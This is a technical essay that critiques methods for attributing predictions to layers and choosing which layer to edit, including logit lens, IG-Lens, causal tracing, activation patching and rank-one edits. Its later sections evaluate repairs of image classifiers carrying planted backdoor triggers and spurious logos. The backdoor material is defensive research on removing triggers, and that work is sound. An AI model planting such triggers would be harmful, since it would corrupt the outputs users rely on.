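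The logit lens applies this final step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. Each reading is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Readings can rise and fall from layer to layer, and they can be misleading in early layers because the unembedding was not trained on those layers' hidden states.

### IG-Lens

*IG-Lens* uses integrated gradients to divide the probability of one token among the layers. Let p(s) be the probability that the final normalisation, unembedding and softmax give the token when the hidden state is s. Choose some layers, always including the last, and call their hidden states s₁, s₂, …, sₖ. The baseline s₀ is an average hidden state for the sequence. The path runs in straight segments from s₀ to s₁, from s₁ to s₂ and so on, and each layer receives the integral over the segment that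 ends at it:

IGⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∇p(sⱼ₋₁ + a(sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁)) · (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) da.

The proof that these amounts add up takes two steps. By completeness, each integral equals the change in p from one end of its segment to the other:

IGⱼ = p(sⱼ) − p(sⱼ₋₁).

Adding up the layers gives

[p(s₁) − p(s₀)] + [p(s₂) − p(s₁)] + … + [p(sₖ) − p(sₖ₋₁)] = p(sₖ) − p(s₀).

In this telescoping sum, every reading between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain.

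But p(sⱼ) is the logit-lens reading at layer j, so each layer's total is just the difference between two logit-lens readings. The integral could divide a layer's total among the numbers in the hidden state, but *IG-Lens* reports only the totals, and its default procedure doesn't compute gradients. The totals also have the weaknesses of the logit lens, since a misleading reading at one layer distorts the totals for that layer and the next.

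In the paper's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with 16 layers, answers a question about the capital of Vietnam with "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The model splits the city's name into two tokens, "H" and "anoi". The paper leaves out the column for layer 16, but it follows from the totals:

| Token | Up to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
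| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Vietnam | 0.504 | 0.041 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.119 | 1.000 |
| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

The word "capital", which is repeated from the question, is readable by layer 12, while the city's name becomes readable only in the last two layers. For "capital", the readings above the baseline are 0.959, 0.992, 0.911, 0.991 and 1.000, so the negative amount at layer 14 is a drop in the logit lens reading that layer 15 reverses.

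*IG-Lens* also gives each token an onset, the earliest layer by which a fixed fraction of the total has appeared. The onset of "capital" is 12, but this could mean any layer up to 12. The rows add up without any earlier column, so the amount for layer 12 seems to include everything below it. Each amount depends on which layers we choose, because it includes everything since the previous chosen layer. Negative amounts are also a problem because the current onset rule ignores signs. *IG-Lens* proposes a stricter rule for later tests, under which the running total must reach the fraction and stay there.

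*IG-Lens* acknowledges that getting an exact sum means ignoring a layer's effects through later layers. For example, an early layer might detect the logo and write this into a part of the hidden state that the unembedding ignores, and a later layer might then read it and raise the score for "tench" by 3. The early layer would get 0 and the later one 3, although stopping either would prevent the error. The early layer might even be easier to repair.

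The paper recommends direct logit attribution to readers who want a layer's total effect. That method applies the unembedding separately to what each component adds to the hidden state, usually with the normalisation frozen. It gives amounts that add up in logits, but it also leaves out effects through later layers, so it doesn't measure the total effect.

*IG-Lens* proposes a causal test but reports no results from it. Removing or replacing the output of the layer where a token has its onset should lower the token's probability more than doing the same at another layer. This test could well fail for early layers, because removing one also removes its effects through the layers above, and the onset doesn't measure those effects. The paper also proposes testing whether harder tokens have later onsets.

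The same subtraction could be applied to a clean and a corrupted input. At each layer, the method would subtract the logit-lens reading for the corrupted input from the reading for the clean one. The difference at the start plus its changes from layer to layer equals the prediction gap. This would be easiest in a vision transformer, whose hidden states keep the same length. In ResNet-18, the final classifier takes 512 features, but the first three stages produce 64, 128 and 256, so without extra trained components it could be applied only to the outputs of the last two of the eight blocks.

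### Attribution inside a transformer layer

A transformer layer has several parts, and one might want to know which part to edit. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) apply integrated gradients at the boundaries between these parts in BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. In each layer, the attention heads first combine information from different tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. A skip connection goes around each of these two steps.

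Integrated gradients needs a single output number, but each part outputs a list of numbers, so Suzuki and colleagues use the distance between the output and its value at the baseline. They attribute each head's output to the tokens entering the layer, then attribute the layer's output to the heads. They divide these attributions by their totals to get shares that add up to 1. To find how much token i contributes to token j through the heads, they multiply i's share in each head by that head's share in the output and add up the products.

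These combined shares add up to 1 with any baselines, so completeness can't show which baselines are suitable. Suzuki and colleagues instead compare the combined shares with those from integrated gradients applied to the whole layer at once. They report the average distance between the two lists over 1,700 English sentences. The "own token" baseline in the table gives every input token the same hidden state as the token whose output is being explained.

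| Whole-layer baseline | Attention baseline | MLP baseline | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own token | Own token | Zero | 0.214 |
| Own token | Own token | Attention output at its baseline | 0.214 |
| Own token | Own token, self-share estimated | Zero | 0.239 |
| Zero | Own token, self-share estimated | Zero | 0.769 |
| Zero | Own token, self-share estimated | Attention output at its baseline | 0.770 |
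| Zero | Zero | Zero | 0.777 |

Using the token's own hidden state as the attention baseline gave the best agreement. Setting the MLP baseline to zero or to the output that attention produces at its own baseline made almost no difference. Suzuki and colleagues caution that distances are comparable only between rows with the same whole-layer baseline.

Their treatment of the skip connection may explain part of this pattern. When they attribute the layer's output to the heads, they hold the skip connection around attention at its actual value. With the own-token baseline, the token's hidden state doesn't change along the line, so the skip connection is also fixed in the whole-layer calculation. With a zero baseline, the whole-layer calculation changes the skip connection from zero to its actual value, and the combined shares leave out the effect of that change. Dividing by the totals hides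 the omission. In the earlier block, the branch would get a share of 100% although it carries only 2 of the 3.

When we compare a clean input with a corrupted one, the corrupted run supplies a matching baseline at every boundary, because each part receives what the previous part produced. But the skip connection usually differs between the two runs, so it needs its own attribution. *LIG* measures contributions to a layer's output, not to the model's final answer, so it doesn't identify which layer to repair. Once we know the layer, it could help us choose between attention and the MLP.

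## What it means for a layer to be responsible

Yang and colleagues describe the highest-scoring layer in two ways. An edit there should shrink the gap most, and the layer is the one "most responsible" for the failure. These descriptions can point to different layers, because "responsible" has at least five meanings here:

- The clean and corrupted runs first diverge at this layer.
- The layer's features carry the prediction gap.
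- Restoring the layer's clean features during a corrupted run brings back the right answer.
- The layer's weights learned the fault during training.
- An edit to the layer's weights repairs the failure better than the same kind of edit elsewhere.

The layer score is meant to identify the layer where an edit works best. Yang and colleagues derive it from the effect of a small edit. They test it by editing each layer separately and treating the layer with the best result as the right one. This test can't show whether the fault arose in a different layer.

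### A network in which the meanings disagree

An example network takes three numbers as input: s for lizard scales, r for a red logo and b for a blue version of the same logo. Each is 1 if the feature is in the photo and 0 if it isn't. A positive output means "lizard" and a negative one means "fish".

Layer 1 copies the three numbers. Layer 2 passes on s and adds the two logo numbers to get m = r + b. Layer 3 outputs f = s − 2m. Suppose training on mislabelled photos changed only layer 2. Before that training, both weights leading to m were 0, so m was always 0 and its weight of −2 in layer 3 had no effect.

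The clean photo has s = 1 and no logo, so its output is 1. The red logo lowers the output to −1, so the gap is 2. We make a rank-one edit in each layer separately, using only this pair of photos. We compute C from many lizard photos without a logo and a smaller number with one, where half the logos are red and half are blue. The direction C⁻¹k\* then lies exactly along r in layers 1 and 2 and along m in layer 3.

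The edit in layer 1 stops the layer from copying r, and the edit in layer 2 sets the weight from r to m to 0. Both edits remove the red logo's effect and keep the blue logo's. The edit in layer 3 changes the weight on m from −2 to 0, which removes the effect of both logos.

| Layer | Features, clean photo | Features, red logo | Total attribution | Did the bad labels change it? | Blue logo after the edit |
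| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | No | Still "fish" |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | Yes | Still "fish" |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | No | "Lizard" |

The runs first diverge in layer 1, the fault is in the weights of layer 2, and the best place to edit is layer 3. The two remaining meanings don't single out a layer, because every layer carries the whole gap and restoring all the clean features of any layer gives the clean output.

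The best layer to edit also depends on the photos we use to judge the edits. If we judge them only on the red logo, all three edits are perfect.

The layer score picks the wrong layer in this network. The list of attributions has a length of 2 in every layer, but C⁻¹k\* is half as long in layer 3 as in the others, because twice as many photos share the key there. Layer 3 therefore gets the lowest score, and the method would edit one of the layers that leave the blue logo working. This one invented network shows that the score can miss the responsible layer, but not how often that happens in trained networks.

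Two of the meanings are hard to use in practice. Taken literally, the layer where the runs diverge is the first one that receives the logo, nearly always the first layer of the network. To find the weights in which the network learned the fault, we would need a fault-free version of the same network. An experimenter could train a network on clean photos, continue training it on the mislabelled ones, and then restore the old weights one layer at a time. Yang and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks for 90 epochs on data that already contained the logos, so they had no fault-free version to compare.

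### Activation patching

Activation patching tests directly whether restoring some features restores the answer. We run the clean photo and store its features. We then run the corrupted photo, replace some of its features with the stored ones, and let the layers above continue as usual. The fraction of the gap that the patch recovers is

(f_patched − f(x̃)) / (f(x) − f(x̃)),

which is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it restores the clean output. The method needs no gradients and no line between the inputs.

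Patching a whole layer is uninformative if every path through the network passes through that layer. If h(x) is the layer's features and u is the computation above them, replacing h(x̃) with h(x) during the corrupted run gives u(h(x)) = f(x), whatever the network has learned. A useful patch must leave part of the corrupted signal in place, such as by replacing a single feature, one area of the image, or the branch of a block while the skip connection stays corrupted.

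Partial patches are hard to interpret when a failure has more than one cause. If a photo in the small network has both logos, m is 2 and the output is −3. Restoring r in layer 1 raises the output to −1, which recovers half the gap but leaves the answer at "fish". Restoring m in layer 2 recovers the whole gap. We can also patch in the opposite direction. Copying the corrupted value of r into the clean run changes the answer from "lizard" to "fish", so the red logo can cause the error alone, even though restoring r doesn't correct the answer for the photo with both logos.

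Causal tracing is the version of patching that Meng and colleagues used on language models. They add random noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject. In an example about the Space Needle, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the clean features at one token and one layer at a time. The other tokens stay corrupted, so the patch is partial and its effect can differ between layers.

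A single layer often contributes too little to measure, so researchers usually restore several adjacent layers together, which makes the location less precise. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the largest effects shifted towards both ends of the network as they restored fewer layers at a time.

### Tracing and the choice of a layer to edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, assuming that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, completed correctly, and traced each fact through the model's MLPs, restoring five layers at a time. Then they used ROME, Meng and colleagues' rank-one edit, to replace each fact with a false one. They repeated each edit in nine layers and measured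 the rise in the false answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in these results, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing. In layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13).

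Little variation was left for tracing to explain. The edits achieved over 96% of the possible rise on average in every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably comes from edits failing in the last layer. On a more demanding measure, whether the edit also works when the prompt is reworded, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%.

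The result held on a second set of facts, on the model GPT2-XL, and when Hase and colleagues set features to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing should have been most likely to work.

However, inserting a false fact is quite different from repairing a failure. Hase and colleagues tried several other tasks, and one of them, Fact Forcing, is close to the repair in the lizard photo example. They give the model the noised prompt and edit the model to produce the right answer despite the noise. The next table shows how much of the variation they could explain in this task. MEMIT is a relative of ROME that spreads the edit over several layers.

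| Editing method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 69.7% | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |
| ROME, one layer | 42.2% | 42.5% |
| MEMIT, five layers | 34.5% | 35.4% |

The largest gain in any task was 3.2 percentage points, for fine-tuning five layers. For ROME, which makes the same kind of edit as Yang and colleagues, the gain was only 0.3 points.

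Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what several other layers contribute, so many layers could store a given fact even though only some do. They conclude that tracing and editing are used to answer different questions.

This removes one reason for trusting the layer score. Even if a layer's attributions correctly showed where the logo's effect is strongest, another layer might still be better to edit. But this doesn't refute the score, which is meant to estimate the effect of an edit without first locating where the model keeps its information.

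### Is a separate choice for each input worth making?

If the layer matters so much more than the fact, one fixed layer might work for every fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested this in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* by editing every layer for every fact, on three language models and five datasets. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that did best on average. On one dataset, GPT-2 XL learned 99.9% of the new answers with the fixed layer and 100% with the best layer for each fact. The largest differences they point out were on a set of biographies, where GPT-2 XL scored 83% with the fixed layer and 89% with the best layer for each fact, and Gemma3-12B scored 85% and 93%.

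These figures make choosing a layer for each fact look better than it would be in practice, because nobody knows the best layer for a fact before trying them all. Datta and colleagues chose the fixed layer using a tenth of the data, and on the rest it did nearly as well as the best fixed layer for that data.

For image classifiers, the best layer changes with the dataset and the type of failure. If it doesn't also change between two photos with the same logo, it would be safer to choose a layer once for each type of failure, using several pairs, than to score one pair at a time.

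Datta and colleagues use the gradients of the loss with respect to a layer's weights to find a good fixed layer without trial edits. They compute one gradient for the old answer and one for the new, multiply the two entry by entry, and add up the products over many facts. With GPT-2 XL, the layers chosen this way beat those from causal tracing in nearly every comparison, and their overall score was 71%, against an average of 63% for three randomly chosen layers. With LLaMA2-7B, the scores were 86% and 83%, so choosing the layer carefully doesn't always help much. Unlike causal tracing, this measure and the coefficient G_l both start from the weights that an edit would change.

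The evidence for choosing a layer for each input is mixed. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma3, a model that handles text and images. Edits succeeded 96.0% of the time when layers were chosen for each input, compared with 95.2% for layers chosen by causal tracing and 94.8% for the last three layers. But edits to layers chosen for each input carried over to related inputs less often than edits using tracing (91.1% against 93.3%). On a stricter test of how well edits carry over, choosing layers for each input did best, though only slightly better than tracing.

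Tracing is a better guide to where to edit when researchers compare average effects. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), edits worked better at the layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects. This is compatible with the GPT-J results, because a layer can be a good place to edit most facts even if the tracing effect there doesn't predict which facts will be easy to change.

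*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studies models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and a measure that multiplies activations by gradients both pointed to the early and middle layers at the last word of the subject. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with this range, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

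Only one of these comparisons, Chun and Hur's *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, involves integrated gradients. In GPT2-XL, integrated gradients selected layer 1 and causal tracing selected layer 17. Editing with ROME succeeded on 65.6% of facts at layer 1 and 99.9% at layer 17. The ROME edits at layer 1 also did more damage to unrelated facts. With MEMIT, however, editing the layers selected by integrated gradients preserved unrelated facts better than editing those selected by causal tracing.

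Integrated gradients did poorly here, but this result is weaker evidence about the version that uses clean and corrupted pairs. Chun and Hur scaled each feature up from zero instead of starting from a corrupted input, and their scores didn't account for the direction of the edit. A fair test would use the same pairs for both methods and compare the layers each one chooses with the results of editing every layer.

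### What a successful edit proves

Researchers often take a successful edit as evidence that they have found where a behaviour comes from. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how weak this evidence can be. They tested Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Earlier researchers had trained a small classifier on each head to tell true answers from false ones, picked the 16 heads where it worked best, and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to those heads' outputs.

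Wang and Veitch first repeated this with 16 randomly chosen heads, which did much worse, as expected if the original heads were special. Then they replaced the fixed vector with the best edit they could find by training. Editing the original heads this way made the model about as truthful and informative as fine-tuning across all its layers did, but editing random heads often worked just as well. When they edited only one head at a time, five of 24 randomly picked heads matched fine-tuning, and none of these five had stood out in the original search.

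The location of the edit had mattered mainly because the editing method was crude. The same may be true of classifiers. With a stronger method, several layers of the ResNet-18 might be equally good to edit, so the choice would matter less. The successful repairs by Yang and colleagues therefore don't show that the chosen layer caused the failure.

### Divergence, patching and ablation on the same failures

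Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, applied several of these tests to the same errors. They changed either the names in 677 school mathematics problems or the way the numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The changes turned a model's right answer into a wrong one on between 29% and 45% of the problems, depending on the model.

They used the logit lens to find the first layer where the top predicted token differed between the two versions. This is more useful than finding the first layer where the two runs differ at all, because it ignores differences that don't yet affect the prediction. They then took 60 failures per model and patched the tokens where the two runs differed, one layer at a time. Finally, they ablated one layer's attention or MLP by setting its output to zero, to see whether the right answer came back.

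| Model | Average layer of first divergence | Answers restored by patching | Average first layer where ablating attention helps | Average first layer where ablating the MLP helps | Best repair rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 9.1 | 3 of 60 | 11.8 | 14.9 | 5.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.0 | 43 of 60 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 0 of 60 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 7.2% |

The tests place the failures in different layers. In Qwen, the predictions diverge around layer 17, but ablation can already restore the answer around layer 4 or 5. An early layer may well write something that only later layers turn into a wrong answer. Some of the restored answers could also be luck, because about sixty ablations were tried on each failure, one for every attention and MLP component. Han and colleagues caution that setting a component to zero may put the model in an unnatural state.

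The layer at which the predictions diverged was also a weak sign of failure. It was earlier on average when the answer flipped, but it distinguished flipped problems from stable ones only slightly better than chance.

Restoring every differing feature in a layer has to restore the next token, so the patching results can't mean that no patch would fix Qwen's failures. Either the patches left out some of the differences, which is easy to do when "$5" and "5 dollars" split into different numbers of tokens, or the changed wording affected later words of the answer through the layers below the patch.

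Han and colleagues then tried to repair the models, partly by fine-tuning the layers their tests had singled out. Llama-3 was the easiest of the three models to patch and to repair, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Even for Llama-3, patching restored 72% of the answers it was tried on, while the best repair restored only 12%. They tried a rank-one edit only on Qwen, which then gave two fewer right answers on 180 problems. Restoring an answer during one run is much easier than changing the weights so that the model gets it right without patching.

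### Causal tests in image classifiers

Yang and colleagues don't compare their score with causal tracing. They say that such methods can't be applied to vision classifiers because the methods rely on tokens, which vision classifiers don't have. This is a weak reason, because patching only requires two runs and some features to exchange between them, and a convolutional layer has many features at each position in the image. Vision transformers do have tokens, each representing a small square of the image.

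The lizard photos are easier to patch than most text because they line up pixel by pixel and the logo serves as the corruption, so there is no need to add noise. The *FlyHack* experiments with contrasting inputs used a very similar method on single connections in a vision model.

In the first few layers of a convolutional network, the features of the two photos differ only near the logo, so restoring that area just removes the logo. Restoring single channels, which are the outputs of one filter across the whole image, or areas away from the logo in deeper layers is more informative. Patching each cell of a 7 × 7 grid in the output of each of ResNet-18's eight blocks would take 392 runs, which is little computation for a network of this size. Given the results on GPT-J, the layer with the largest patching effect is not necessarily the best one to edit. But patching would show whether the attributions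 within a layer are right before anyone turns them into a score.

In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022) had already run a causal test on single misclassified photos. To find the filters behind each error, they took the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight and averaged its size over each filter. In ResNet-50, filters in early layers had larger gradients on almost any photo, so ranking filters by these raw averages would have singled out the early layers nearly every time. They therefore subtracted each filter's average over the validation photos and divided by its standard deviation. The resulting score measured how unusual the filter's gradient was for that photo.

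After this correction, the deeper layers stood out on misclassified photos. Switching off the 100 most unusual filters lowered the model's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. However, switching off filters corrected at most 12% of the errors, with about 30 filters off. Switching off more began to disable filters that the network needed.

The same correction would be worth trying on the layer score. Some layers may score high on every pair because of their size or the scale of their features. Comparing each layer's score with its usual score on other pairs would remove much of this effect. It would also fully cancel the rescaling that divides a layer's score by 10, as long as the standard deviation used in the correction comes from the same network. However, the correction would favour layers whose scores are unusual for this failure, so a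 layer that is easy to edit for every failure would lose its advantage.

### A negative result on choosing layers by gradients

The best check on any method for choosing layers is to try all the alternatives. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, did this for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. He first measured the gradients in seven groups of layers on the photos the network misclassified, retrained the three groups with the largest gradients, and reported a small improvement. He then retrained each of the 35 possible sets of three groups in the same way. The set his method had chosen came 11th, which a random choice would match or beat 31% of the time, and he withdrew an earlier claim as a result.

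| Rank of 35 | Groups retrained | Net errors corrected, out of 453 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First convolution, first normalisation, stage 3 | 18 |
| 2 | First normalisation, stage 3, stage 4 | 15 |
| 11 | First convolution, stage 2, stage 3 (largest gradients) | 7 |
| 34 | First normalisation, stage 4, final classifier (smallest gradients) | −14 |
| 35 | Stage 1, stage 4, final classifier | −20 |

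The gradients were somewhat informative. Stage 3 had the largest gradient, and sets that included it corrected 6.2 errors on average, while sets without it added 1.4 errors. The three groups with the smallest gradients made a particularly bad set. Pasichnyk concludes that the ranking is better at showing which layers to leave alone. That conclusion needs some caution, because the first normalisation layer ranked sixth of seven but was in all three of the best sets.

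The experiment covers only one trained network, and all 35 results lie within about 0.2 percentage points of the original accuracy. It also differs from the layer score in almost every respect. Pasichnyk used gradients over hundreds of unrelated errors, which may have no single layer at fault, and retrained whole groups of layers instead of making a rank-one edit. A planted logo causes much more uniform errors, so a method could find the right layer for them and still do badly on ordinary mistakes.

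The comparison itself also works well for testing a layer score. Ten of the 34 other results were better than the original improvement, which had looked like a success on its own. A ResNet-18 has only eight candidate layers, so anyone who tests the layer score can edit each one and report the result.

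## How often the method picks the right layer in image classifiers

Yang and colleagues edited every candidate layer, one at a time, in a small set of networks. In each network, they treated the layer whose edit gave the best result as the right one, then checked how high the layer score had ranked that layer. The percentages in brackets are what random guessing would achieve.

| Network | Networks tested | Candidate layers | Right layer ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
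| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 8 | 80% (12.5%) | 100% (37.5%) | 100% (62.5%) |
| ResNet-34 | 5 | 16 | 80% (6.3%) | 80% (18.8%) | 100% (31.3%) |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 2 | 12 | 50% (8.3%) | 100% (25%) | 100% (41.7%) |

On the ResNets, the score clearly beats guessing. A random choice would find the right layer in at least four of five ResNet-18s about once in 900 attempts, and in at least four of five ResNet-34s about once in 14,000. The other results are weaker evidence. Guessing would find the right layer in at least one of the two EfficientNets about one time in six. The perfect top-five result for ResNet-18 would happen by chance almost one time in ten, because five guesses cover five of the eight layers.

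Yang and colleagues write that they trained five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the skin photographs, using two different logos. This could mean five networks in total or five per dataset. Five in total seems more likely, because one network for each logo on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, plus one for the skin photographs, makes five. The ResNet rates are also all multiples of 20%, as they would be if each of five networks counted as one hit or one miss.

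With so few networks, the true success rate could be almost anything. The lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the rate p at which four or more hits in five would happen only 2.5% of the time:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.28.

The upper end is the rate at which four or fewer hits would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.99.

The same calculation for the other results gives these intervals:

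| Hits | Reported rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 1% to 99% |
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 16% to 100% |

The top-ranked layer was the right one in nine of the twelve networks. If we assume that the method works equally well on all three kinds of network, pooling them gives an interval of 43% to 95%. If there were really fifteen ResNet-18s, the interval for an 80% rate would be 52% to 96%. Testing fifty networks with the same 80% rate would narrow it to between 66% and 90%, which is feasible for ResNet-18s trained on the small photos of CIFAR-10.

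We also can't tell from the EfficientNet result whether skip connections lower the score, because the method was tested on only two of these networks and missed on one. Yang and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 and the other on the skin photographs, but don't report which one the method got wrong. This would be useful to know, because the skin photographs are the only case in this test where the misleading cue got into the data by accident.

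### What counts as a hit

All these rates are per network. The method is meant to explain a failure on one input, and it computes the score from one pair of photos, but Yang and colleagues report no success rate per input. They also don't state which pairs they scored or whether different pairs from the same network led to the same layer. These omissions could matter. If the score found the right layer for only 60% of pairs, and they scored one random pair per network, they would still find the right layer in at least four of five networks about a third of the time.

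Measuring how often the method picks the best layer across many inputs would take little extra work. Once the trial edits have shown which layer is best for a network, each further pair needs only new attributions, so one could test a hundred pairs per network. If the best layer changes from pair to pair, the trial edits would have to be repeated for each pair, which would take longer but would show whether choosing a layer for each input is worthwhile.

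Judging by the wording, the top-three and top-five rates seem to measure how often the right layer was among the three or five highest-scoring layers, not how often the highest-scoring layer was among the three or five best to edit. The repair algorithm edits only the highest-scoring layer, so a high top-five rate is of little use to it. It would be useful to someone who wanted to narrow sixteen layers down to five and then try each of them.

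A hit rate also doesn't measure how much worse the chosen layer is than the best one. If editing the best layer of a network leaves 1% of attacks successful, choosing the second-best layer counts as the same miss whether it leaves 1.2% or 40%. Park and Jo found that edits worked well across a broad range of layers in the language model Dream, so a poor choice of layer would often have made little difference there, even though localisation scores had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with editing success.

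Yang and colleagues don't specify which performance measure they used to rank the edited networks. Their plots of individual layers show the network's confidence in the wrong class. A ranking based only on this confidence would leave out any loss of accuracy on ordinary photos, and could put a different layer first than a ranking that included it.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline. If the same layer happened to be best in most of the ResNet-18s, always choosing that layer would match the method's score without any attributions. The trial edits already provide the data to test this rule, as well as the usual rule of editing the last convolutional layer.

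### How much the best layer varies

Yang and colleagues edited each layer of a ResNet-18 in turn and found that the best layer to edit, and the order of the other layers, differed between datasets and types of failure. This is evidence against choosing the layer by a fixed rule.

The variation in the best layer is a good reason not to edit the last layer automatically. It is less clear whether the dataset and the type of failure cause this variation, because Yang and colleagues describe only one network for each combination. Two networks trained on the same photos from different random starting weights might also have different best layers. Training several copies of each network would separate the two explanations. If the best layer differed between copies, nobody could carry it over from one network to another, and a method for choosing a layer for each new network would be even more useful.

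### Repairs at the final layer and at located layers

The repairs give indirect evidence about the choice of layer. Yang and colleagues compared a version that edits only the final layer with the full method, which scores the layers again after each round of editing. They used one pair of photos for each repair in the table below, but ten pairs for the skin photographs and Waterbirds.

"Attack success" is the percentage of photos with the logo that the network gives the attacker's label. "Accuracy gap" is the network's accuracy on photos with the cue minus its accuracy on photos without it, in percentage points. Lower is better for every measure except accuracy. The two planted cues are the Firefox and Phoenix logos. BlockMNIST is the set of stacked digit blocks used to study feature leakage.

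| Failure | Measure | No repair | Final layer | Located layers | Overall accuracy, final layer | Overall accuracy, located layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox trigger, CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 99.94 | 2.57 | 1.34 | 92.93 | 93.65 |
| Firefox trigger, ImageNet | Attack success | 87.24 | 3.01 | 1.61 | 67.87 | 66.77 |
| Phoenix trigger, CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 99.79 | 4.49 | 0.65 | 93.32 | 93.37 |
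| Phoenix trigger, ImageNet | Attack success | 78.24 | 15.24 | 6.15 | 66.06 | 66.74 |
| Spurious Firefox logo, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy gap | 5.58 | 2.23 | 1.86 | 93.19 | 92.93 |
| Spurious Firefox logo, ImageNet | Accuracy gap | 10.41 | 6.25 | 4.17 | 67.64 | 67.50 |
| Patches in skin photographs | Accuracy gap | 26.00 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 79.50 | 80.00 |
| Backgrounds in Waterbirds | Accuracy on worst group | 62.90 | 66.84 | 69.18 | 87.64 | 87.68 |
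| Leakage in BlockMNIST | Leakage score | 3.597 | 2.655 | 2.417 | 98.97 | 99.03 |

The full method did better than editing only the final layer in all nine comparisons. If the two were equally good, that would happen about once in 500 times, so the advantage is probably real. But it is usually small compared with the improvement from editing the final layer alone, which was between 63% and 99% of the full method's improvement. For the Firefox trigger on CIFAR-10, editing the final layer lowered attack success by 97.4 points, and the full method lowered it by another 1.2.

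In relative terms, the advantage on triggers looks larger, because the full method roughly halved the number of Firefox-logo attacks that still succeeded. But on ImageNet it also lost 1.1 points more accuracy than the final-layer edit while reducing attack success by 1.4 points. The final-layer edit lost only 1.2 of the 3 points of accuracy allowed, so it might have stopped more attacks if it had continued. A fair comparison would measure attack success at the same accuracy loss, or the reverse.

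The most convincing case for the full method is the Phoenix trigger on ImageNet, where attack success fell to 6.15% instead of 15.24% and overall accuracy was higher. The full method's share of the improvement was largest on Waterbirds, where it added 2.3 of the 6.3 points gained on the worst group. Group DRO, a training method designed to raise accuracy on the worst group, gained only 0.7 points in the same experiment.

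Two of the other differences may reflect only a few photos. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photos per class, and most of the accuracies for the spurious logo match whole numbers of photos out of 48. If 48 photos were used, the remaining gap was three photos after the final-layer edit and two after the full method. The skin results are all multiples of half a percentage point, which fits groups of 200 photos. With groups of that size, the gaps of 4.5 and 1.5 points would be nine and three photos.

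A damaged network can also have a small gap. P-ClArC, an earlier method that adds a module to suppress the cue, reduced the gap on CIFAR-10 to 0.23 points, but the network then recognised only about 17% of images in the affected class, with or without the logo. Both versions of the edit kept accuracy on that class above 94%.

### Where most of the improvement comes from

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned only the last convolutional layer, without restricting the direction of the change as a rank-one edit does. With one clean photo, fine-tuning left attack success with the Firefox trigger at 73.07% on CIFAR-10 and 79.91% on ImageNet, and accuracy fell by about 3 points. The rank-one edit to the final layer left attack success at 2.57% and 3.01%, respectively. If "final layer" here also means the last convolutional layer, restricting the edit mattered far more than choosing the layer.

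Fine-tuning with twenty clean photos still left 13.22% and 21.86%. P-ClArC did best of the three earlier repair methods tested, leaving 6.21% and 8.09% with twenty photos, but it reduced accuracy by more than 3.5 points on both datasets. For the spurious logo on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with ten photos widened the accuracy gap from 5.6 to 11.4 points.

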